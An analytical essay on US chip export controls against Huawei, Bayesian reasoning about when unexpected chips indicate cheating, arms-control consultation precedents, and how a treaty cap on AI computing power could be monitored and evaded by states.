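Most of the November rule concerns chips that never enter China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that no one could lawfully ship to it in China.

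An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (the capacity of about 760 H100s) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres that work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. Operators that already provide this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

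The rule also applies to later changes in use. If a data centre buys its chips for other customers and then starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

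The Entity List's restrictions also still do not cover unlisted companies that listed firms own. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to such companies, which could have covered many of the unlisted factories and suppliers around Huawei, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would probably not have covered Sophgo, because there is no public evidence that Huawei owned it.

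## When should an unexpected chip count as evidence of cheating?

An analyst who used surprise as the test for cheating would have been wrong about both chips. The Mate 60 Pro's processor was largely domestic, made by SMIC mostly with tools it had been allowed to buy, but it startled observers, and many suspected evasion. The Ascend 910Bs that laboratories opened contained dies that TSMC had made for an apparent front company. Observers had credited that accelerator to Chinese progress, and it was roughly what they expected of SMIC.

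A surprising chip is one that was unlikely under the innocent explanations the analyst considered, but it may have been just as unlikely if someone was cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a notorious case of ignoring the second possibility. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. But double murders are also very rare, and both explanations account for two deaths, so the deaths alone favoured neither. The paediatrician had also squared the chance of a single death, 1 in 8,543, which wrongly treated the deaths as independent even though brothers share genes and a home. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

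The correct comparison uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if someone cheated, divided by the chance of seeing it if nobody did. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind, even if it is surprising.

### The phone processor in numbers

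Each chip had five possible explanations. "Cheating" means that the chip depended on illegally obtained tools, third-party diversion or smuggling. It does not include SMIC's sale of the finished processor to Huawei. The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The prior is what a reasonable analyst might have believed in the week of the phone's launch, and the next three columns give the chance of each observation if the explanation were true.

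| Explanation | Prior | Process measurements | Purchase records | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese foundry, lawful tools | 35% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 78% |
| Chinese foundry, illegal tools | 15% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Old stock | 30% | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.05 | under 0.1% |
| Third-party diversion | 18% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Smuggling | 2% | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.05 | under 0.1% |

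Each row's probability is the product of its entries divided by the sum of the products for all five rows. The probability of cheating starts at 35 percent, falls to 30 percent after the teardown and 18 percent after the purchase records, then rises to 22 percent after the volume estimates.

The teardown got most of the attention, but it did little to settle whether there had been cheating. It all but ruled out old stock and foreign foundries as the chip's source, but it could not show whether the tools used to make the chip were illegal or lawful, because the die looks the same either way.

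The relevant records for this chip are those of SMIC's suppliers. Licence approvals and SMIC's published capacity suggest that it already owned most of the machines it needed. This is the strongest evidence in the case, and it counts against SMIC having depended on illegal machines. The production volume is weak evidence that it did, because a factory that runs for years needs spare parts, which SMIC may have obtained illegally.

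Other records could reverse the result. BIS found in 2026 that Applied Materials had illegally shipped machines to SMIC. If such a finding is three times as likely when the 7nm line depended on illegal tools as when it didn't, the probability of cheating rises from 22 to 46 percent. A record showing that those machines were used on the line that made Huawei's chip would raise it much further.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. A more suspicious analyst who swaps the first two priors, giving illegal tools 35 percent and lawful tools 15, starts with a 55 percent probability of cheating and ends at 61 percent after the same three observations. The two analysts now disagree more than before, even though they saw the same evidence and neither made an arithmetic mistake. The teardown ruled out old stock, an innocent explanation, and each analyst moved most of that probability to whichever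 remaining explanation they already favoured.

### The accelerator in numbers

For the Ascend 910B, the analyst starts out fairly confident that SMIC made the die. The overall probability of cheating is again 35 percent, but most of it now comes from the possibility of illegal tools.

| Explanation | Prior | Process measurements | Order records | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese foundry, lawful tools | 60% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
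| Chinese foundry, illegal tools | 25% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| Old stock | 5% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| Third-party diversion | 9% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 98.7% |
| Smuggling | 1% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |

In this case, the teardown changed the probability of cheating most, raising it from 35 to 79 percent. TSMC had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020, so the only innocent explanation left was old stock. The order records then raised the probability to 97 percent, because a matching order from Sophgo would be a strange coincidence if Huawei had been using up dies from 2020. That step uses a likelihood ratio of only ten because the public account of the order comes from unnamed people. Without the teardown, the same records would have raised the probability only to 64 percent.

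The volume adds little, raising the probability of diversion to 99 percent. An order of two to three million dies fits diversion well, but the people who estimated that number probably knew about the same orders, so counting it as fully independent evidence would repeat the paediatrician's mistake.

The starting estimate matters much less here than it did for the phone. An analyst who initially gave diversion only a 1 percent chance, and lawful Chinese production 68 percent, would still end up thinking diversion was 89 percent likely. But these figures apply to the dies that were examined, and a few teardowns cannot show what share of all Ascends contained diverted dies.

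### Why were the starting points so poor?

Outsiders knew so little about SMIC's production that they could assume what suited them. In autumn 2023 CSIS found no public data on how quickly SN2, the plant that made the 7nm chips, was increasing its output, and published yield estimates ranged from terrible to excellent.

Some useful evidence was public, though. In June 2020 the Chinese brokerage Guolian Securities reported that SMIC planned to process 35,000 7nm wafers a month at SN2. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally acquired enough lithography machines for more than 50,000 advanced wafers a month (14nm and 7nm combined). CSIS's industry sources considered this reasonable. They also said that SMIC had received a lot of technical advice from foreigners, and that after October 2022 only people not covered by the American rules provided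 it. An analyst who took this into account would have thought lawful Chinese production more likely beforehand and been less surprised by the phone.

People who attributed the accelerator to SMIC seem to have relied on one another. SMIC was the obvious candidate, and each article that named it made the next one look better supported. If one careful attribution deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, the ratio is still 3 after ten articles repeat it. A reader who treats them as ten independent findings will multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000.

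Many of the people making public claims also had an interest in the answer. Huawei benefits from seeming self-reliant, and Chinese state media used the phone to argue that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". American officials had rules to defend. Gina Raimondo told an interviewer in April 2024 that the phone's chip was "years behind" American ones, Fortune (2024) reported. That was correct but irrelevant to how SMIC had made the chip. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, stressed at a hearing that SMIC's process was "low-yield", according to the South China Morning Post. At the same hearing, Michael McCaul, who wanted stricter controls, called 7nm chips the "gateway" to artificial intelligence, Export Compliance Daily reported. Analysts sell reports and subscriptions, and shocking results attract more buyers.

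A speaker with a stake in the matter may still be right, but a statement they would make whether or not it was true is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Huawei had no reason to mention the TSMC dies in its accelerators, so its silence was not evidence that SMIC had made the dies. TSMC's report to the authorities that its chips might have reached a restricted company is much better evidence, because it exposed TSMC to a penalty.

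### Who made it, was it legal, and did the government know?

Identifying who made a chip, deciding whether someone broke a rule and showing that a government was involved require different evidence, though public debate often treated them as a single question. A laboratory can usually identify the manufacturer. To decide whether someone broke a rule, investigators need the text of the rule, the contracts and evidence of what each party knew. To show that a government directed or knew of the breach, they need evidence such as internal messages, payments or testimony from officials.

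The answers can also differ for the same chip. SMIC probably made the phone's processor with mostly lawful tools, but it appears to have broken American law by selling the chip to Huawei. Estevez separated these questions in his March 2024 testimony, where he assumed that SMIC was the manufacturer but said only that a violation was possible.

The Chinese government supported the work behind the phone. CSIS reports that SMIC told its government investors about its plans for more advanced production, and that in March 2023 Beijing reportedly put Huawei and SMIC at the centre of a programme for self-reliance in chips. This is good evidence that officials wanted such a chip and knew SMIC was working towards one, but weak evidence that they ordered anyone to deceive an American exporter. Selling a Chinese chip to a Chinese company also broke no promise that China had made.

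Public accounts of the Sophgo order mention companies but no officials. Going from "the dies were diverted" to "China cheated" requires assuming that the government directed the diversion, which is the weakest step in the argument. If there were a 99 percent chance that the dies were diverted, and a 20 percent chance that the government directed the diversion if it happened, the chance of a government-directed diversion would be only about 20 percent.

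This matters most for agreements between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced governments will be the ones trying to evade verification. That is sensible when designing safeguards, which have to withstand the most capable opponent, but it would be a poor assumption for interpreting a particular chip, because a company can have its own commercial reasons to cheat. A government that learns of the cheating and does nothing may still be at fault, but accusing it of that is different from accusing it of directing the cheating.

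### How sure should an accuser be?

The answer depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability of cheating, C_false the cost of accusing an innocent party and C_missed the cost of letting a cheat continue. On average, an accusation costs (1 − p) × C_false and silence costs p × C_missed. Accusing is therefore the better choice if

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

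p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50 percent.

If a false accusation of breaking an arms agreement is also nine times as bad as missed cheating, perhaps because the accused country might leave the agreement, the threshold for an accusation is 90 percent. Even the suspicious analyst, at 61 percent, should not have made an accusation over the phone's processor. For the accelerator, the teardown alone would not have been enough, at 79 percent, but the teardown and the order records together would have been.

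Even a guarded public statement can hurt the accused company financially. SMIC's shares fell by as much as 5.5 percent in Hong Kong after Estevez's testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024), though he had made no definite accusation against the company.

Missing real cheating can be a worse mistake than acting on a false alarm if it gives the cheat a lasting advantage. The probability of cheating needed to justify action would then fall below 50 percent, and a government might reasonably act on evidence that would not convince a court. Two governments can therefore agree on the evidence but disagree about whether to act, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

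A high probability may also be a bad basis for an accusation if it comes almost entirely from the prior. In a case legal philosophers discuss, a woman is run down by a bus she cannot identify, in a town where one company owns 80 percent of the buses. The company is probably responsible, yet most people feel that she should not win a lawsuit on that figure alone. The suspicious analyst's 61 percent has a similar weakness. The analyst's estimate was nearly that high before anyone opened the phone, so it would persuade only people who already distrusted SMIC.

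Each possible action has its own probability threshold. If failing to ask a necessary question does nine times as much harm as asking an unnecessary one, asking is justified whenever the probability of cheating exceeds 10 percent. For both chips, the probability was well above that before anyone had taken them apart.

### The case for asking first

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise such questions about compliance with their first agreements on nuclear weapons. It met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of their discussions.

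One of the agreements banned work on additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building more silos at several launch sites, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. But their design was unusual, and when the United States raised the matter, the Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities. The United States continued to watch the sites and discussed the matter with the Soviets again in 1975 and 1976. The additional intelligence supported the Soviet explanation, and in early 1977 the United States closed the discussion, while reserving the right to reopen it.

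New silos at a missile base were about as likely whether or not the Soviet Union was cheating. The Soviet reply was weak evidence, because a cheat would also have offered an innocent explanation. But it was specific enough that the Americans now knew what to look for, and they could check it without having publicly accused the Soviet Union of something it had not done.

Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told the committee that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders announced a "violation". He also thought that governments should raise concerns as soon as they had established the facts, because delay creates suspicion and may encourage the other side to test them. The main disadvantage of raising a concern is that it can reveal how the government found out. Graybeal believed that Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence was one of the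 best deterrents to cheating.

The Soviets also questioned American conduct. During construction work, the Americans covered their missile silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. They said the shelters kept out the weather, but the Soviets complained that they hid the silos from satellites. The United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. A country that expects its own innocent conduct will sometimes look suspicious has reason to prefer questions to accusations.

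### Does consultation give a cheat more time?

It can, as a case from the same commission shows. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart that the radar broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

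In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed the "numerous explanations" about space they had been given. In August 1988 the U.S. government complained in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* that it had been urging the Soviet Union for more than five years to dismantle the radar.

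The delay was tolerable because such a radar takes years to build and cannot be hidden. The Los Angeles Times expected it to be working in 1987, but in August 1988 it was still unfinished and the Americans had seen construction slow down. With chips, there is much less time for consultations. Huawei apparently received its TSMC dies over about two years, so consultations as long as those about the silos would have ended well after the last delivery.

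Extending the threshold formula shows how long to wait before making an accusation. Suppose a cheating party makes its gains evenly over two years, and an innocent party has an 80 percent chance of clearing itself if asked. Waiting t months then adds an expected loss of p × (t/24) × C_missed and avoids an expected loss of (1 − p) × 0.8 × C_false. If a false accusation is again nine times as harmful as missed cheating, and the probability of cheating is 97 percent, asking first is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five months, and this limit gets shorter as the evidence of cheating gets stronger.

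A deadline also makes a refusal to answer more informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or make the refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a refusal is ambiguous, because an innocent party may have commercial or military secrets to protect.

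Whoever asks for an explanation can also stop the suspicious activity while waiting for an answer. In October 2024 TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the authorities, three months before the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List. If Sophgo had been innocent, the suspension would have delayed some of its orders. That is a much smaller harm than a public accusation, so a suspension needs much less evidence to justify it.

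## What do the episodes predict for monitoring a cap on computing power?

Several groups of researchers have proposed a compute cap, an agreed limit on how much AI computing power a party may hold, concentrate or use. No government has accepted one. If the United States and China did, each would need to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for. Outsiders have tried to answer some of these questions about Huawei without China's help, and their successes and mistakes suggest how well monitoring would work.

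### What would a cap limit?

Some proposals limit the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Others limit how fast a group of chips may calculate, or how many chips may work together without supervision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four specify a level for the cap. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The other three, also from 2025, are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

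An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the table converts limits on speed into numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Largest training run | Largest group of chips | Supervision or licensing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | not specified | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
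| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the strictest proposal would allow.

The length of a prohibited training run depends on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take just over a day. A low cap on training therefore works only if inspectors also know about fairly small groups of chips.

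### How would inspectors keep count?

A complete system would count chips as factories make them, register where they go, gather them at sites that inspectors can visit, and check what they run.

Monitors would start counting chips at the foundry because few factories make them. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow logic dies and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that following chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites.

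Governments would have 120 days to register the location, quantity and serial numbers of chips in every group more powerful than 16 H100s. They would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write off good chips as scrap.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups of chips would have to move them to supervised sites. They expect monitors to cover sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Reaching the smallest registered groups could take two years.

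At the supervised sites, inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training requires much more communication between them than running a finished model does. The operator would have to show that the chips had too few unexplained working hours for a prohibited run. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

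Avellar and Grunewald describe checks for American export controls that governments could introduce within about a year and later reuse for an agreement, though they don't propose a cap. In one check, the random return request, an inspector picks chips by serial number and the owner has to send them to an embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If the Singapore company Megaspeed really could not have handed over the 50,000 accelerators missing from its 136,000, seven random requests would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. These requests cost less than visiting every site, and an owner could not meet them with dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case.

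### Where would the system have caught Huawei's chips?

The phone would not have broken any of these caps, because the draft treaty covers AI chips and lets members sell each other phone processors freely. But SMIC's 7nm line could also make accelerators, so monitors would have been in the factory. SMIC was selling 7nm mining chips by July 2022, so the monitors would have known about the process at least 13 months before the Mate 60 Pro surprised Washington.

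They might have objected instead to SMIC's development of N+2. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, so this work could have been a violation even if every resulting die went into a phone. Teardowns would be well suited to enforcing this rule, because a laboratory can buy a phone in a shop and examine how its chip was made. Finding a denser process than any the country has declared would be good evidence of forbidden research.

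Monitors could have stopped Sophgo's order for the accelerator dies before TSMC made any wafers if they had examined the design. Scher and colleagues write that today's AI chips are recognisable by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. TSMC could have seen the connections for that memory in the layout of Huawei's die.

If nobody had checked the design, the register should have exposed the diversion next, because the dies would have left TSMC without arriving at a declared packaging plant or data centre. With updates every 90 days, someone comparing the records should have noticed within a few months of the first deliveries, probably in 2023. That is still slow for an order this large. If TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies at an even rate from January 2023 to September 2024, Huawei received about 410,000 every three months, equivalent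 to roughly 160,000 H100s. The 14 days' notice for transfers could have prevented even the first delivery, but only if TSMC had recognised the dies as AI chips, which also depends on someone checking the design.

The discovery came only in October 2024, after millions of dies had shipped, and it depended on a laboratory obtaining an accelerator that Huawei was selling. A government hoarding such dies for a secret project would not sell them, so laboratories would have no sample to examine.

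### How would anyone find a hidden stockpile?

Inspectors would have to search for hidden computing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities.

A large data centre is easy to spot unless someone has made a special effort to hide it. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

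*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines a secret network spread over many small sites in the United States. About 235,000 places use enough electricity to disguise a group of 16 chips, and a network of 130 such groups could complete a prohibited training run in two years. The chance that n random inspections miss all 130 is roughly

(1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 percent after about 5,400 inspections. Spread over the two years, that is 2,700 a year, in line with the paper's own figure of fewer than 3,000. This is a lot of work but within the means of a large country.

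The calculation works because the chips are in use and spread across many places. If they were all stored switched off in a single warehouse, they would draw no power, and inspectors would need to visit 95 percent of the candidate buildings, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding them, so they would need a tip from someone involved.

A government could also hide data centers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents under water is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Technicians could work much more easily in mines.

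### What could 1 percent of a foundry's wafers hide?

Monitoring a declared factory is also difficult, because even good records leave small discrepancies. Suppose SMIC processes 45,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025, and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. Suppose also that the missing 1 percent goes into secret accelerators like the Ascend 910C, each of which has two dies and 0.79 times the rated performance of an H100.

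| | 20% of dies work | 50% of dies work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing wafers per month | 450 | 450 |
| Dies on those wafers | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Working dies | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| Accelerators | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| H100-equivalents per month | 2,800 | 7,100 |

If a quarter of the accelerators failed during packaging, the last row would fall to between 2,100 and 5,300.

One month of diverted wafers would yield 180 to 440 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty would leave unsupervised. That is still far less than the largest data centres had in 2025, which was more than 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Matching one of those would take 14 to 35 months of diversion, and the largest training clusters are probably bigger by now.

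The missing wafers matter more under a stricter cap. The draft treaty's timings assume 8-bit numbers, for which a 910C counts as only about 0.4 H100s. Even so, one month's accelerators could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three to eight days. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, a cheater would have to collect accelerators for a year and then train for nine months to two years. Accounting accurate to 1 percent would therefore give plenty of warning under a cap of 10^27 FLOP but hardly any under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

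A loose cap may not stay adequate, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 after about six years to keep the same models out of reach. This is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research on training methods.

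### What should monitors expect?

Customer declarations will fail unless somebody also checks the chip design. The evidence is strong, since both the Sophgo order and the Super Micro scheme got past such declarations. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as only slightly effective, because smugglers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. Checking every design would be hard at a foundry with as many products as TSMC, but inspectors could begin with large dies that connect to high-bandwidth memory, which are far fewer.

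Chips made before the agreement will probably be the largest uncertainty. Estimates of the dies diverted through Sophgo differ by a million, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The missing wafers in the example would add at most 85,000 a year, so such diversion would take at least 15 years to match the uncertainty about past smuggling alone. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

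Governments and companies that expected a cap could also stockpile chips while the treaty was being negotiated. They would have much longer than the four weeks Samsung had to rush memory to China before the December 2024 deadline. Uncertainty about how many chips exist should shrink as old ones wear out, provided that monitors track all the new ones, but better training methods would keep the old chips useful for longer.

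It is somewhat less certain that monitors will mistake improving yields for hidden production, since nobody has tried to keep such accounts at a foundry, but the error could be large. If SMIC uses 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies and raises its yield from 20 to 30 percent, it gets an extra 160,000 working dies a month, equivalent to 63,000 H100s, from the same number of wafers. The extra dies would seem to come from a secret factory if an inspector still assumed the old yield. A dishonest foundry could also keep reporting 20 percent and hide all the extra dies, and no wafers would be missing. Inspectors would therefore have to count dies after testing and keep the rejected ones under guard. Analysts disagreed by a factor of two about SMIC's yield on Ascend dies in early 2025, so they could not have distinguished a higher yield from hidden production without access to the foundry.

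Memory may be easier to count than logic dies, at least for now. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the secret accelerators in the example would take 29,000 to 72,000 stacks a month. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Someone who diverted 1 percent of SMIC's wafers would also need 17 to 43 percent of CXMT's output, a far more conspicuous share. Outside China, only Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make this memory.

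This advantage may not last. The slower, phone-like memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR would be harder to count. Epoch AI also cites a forecast that the number of wafers CXMT uses for high-bandwidth memory will grow from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which would make a small diversion much harder to notice. Huawei obtained Samsung stacks through other Chinese buyers, so a count at the memory factory helps only if every later owner reports as well.

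### How far does the comparison with export controls go?

The two episodes probably make monitoring declared factories look harder than it would be under a cap. The United States imposed its export controls on China, which had no reason to help enforce them, so outsiders had to infer SMIC's yield from leaks, phone sales and photographs of its chips. Under a cap, China would let inspectors into its factories in return for access to American ones, and a few visits could settle questions that analysts argued about for years.

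The Mate 60 Pro contradicted only outsiders' expectations. Under a cap, China would declare its production, and a Chinese accelerator would not be suspicious in itself. A chip that did not match the declaration would be much stronger evidence of cheating, because an honest party would rarely produce one. The mismatch could still be a clerical error, so monitors would again have to weigh the risk of a false accusation against the risk of missing cheating.

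American law gave TSMC little reason to investigate Sophgo's order, but under the draft treaty, a foundry with poor records could lose its whole AI chip business. That threat would not help if the Chinese government itself were cheating, since SMIC could hardly refuse to report what Beijing wanted. Taiwan might also be unable to sign the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

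A cap would also restrict the United States, which has far more computing power that it could hide. One percent of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 is 230,000 H100-equivalents, several times what the missing SMIC wafers could provide in a year. Chinese officials would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about accounting errors at TSMC as American officials would about errors at SMIC.

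The comparison makes secret projects look easier to detect than they would be. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government breaking an AI agreement might spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors, and nobody in either Huawei case is known to have made an effort on that scale.

### Who thinks it could work?

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had the political will. They say the vast majority of the methods they describe still need years of research, but that physical inspections can often replace them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that monitoring AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort, but that the prospects are worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

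*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes the most optimistic case about hidden chips. It argues that the first round of registration would leave a cheat few chips to hide, and that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might talk. The argument about technicians is weaker if the sites are larger or the run is smaller. The study of the power grid describes a network of only 130 sites, which a small, carefully chosen crew could maintain. The draft treaty and the work by Scher and Thiergart also come from MIRI, so the three sources are not independent.

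Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of new chips and known data centres to work even under a low cap, because both involve chips that inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. If a government actively conceals a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, they write, inspectors cannot rule out its existence.

The main doubter, the Canadian AI researcher Mark Daley, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records that show whether a laboratory has kept to a cap can also reveal how often it runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less certain and leads it to demand more access. Technical methods can limit what each record reveals, but a rival can combine the records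 with satellite images, job advertisements and other information, and may later use better AI to learn more from them.

Daley also thinks no technical standard can determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the reason for the inspections.

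Random inspections for hidden chips would raise the same difficulty. The power-grid study aims for a 95 percent chance of detection, a goal it describes as largely political. A rational government will not cheat if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the chance of escaping detection times the gain. If the penalty and the gain are equal, any chance above 50 percent is enough, and inspectors would need only about 630 visits a year instead of 2,700. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they would need a 90 percent chance and about 2,100 visits. Two governments that accepted this calculation would still disagree about the number of inspections if they disagreed about how much a secret AI project could gain.

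Despite these doubts, Daley thinks it makes sense to monitor training compute in the near term, because a large training run needs many chips, a lot of power and visible coordination. He expects training compute to become a poorer guide over time, because reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run for inspectors to detect.
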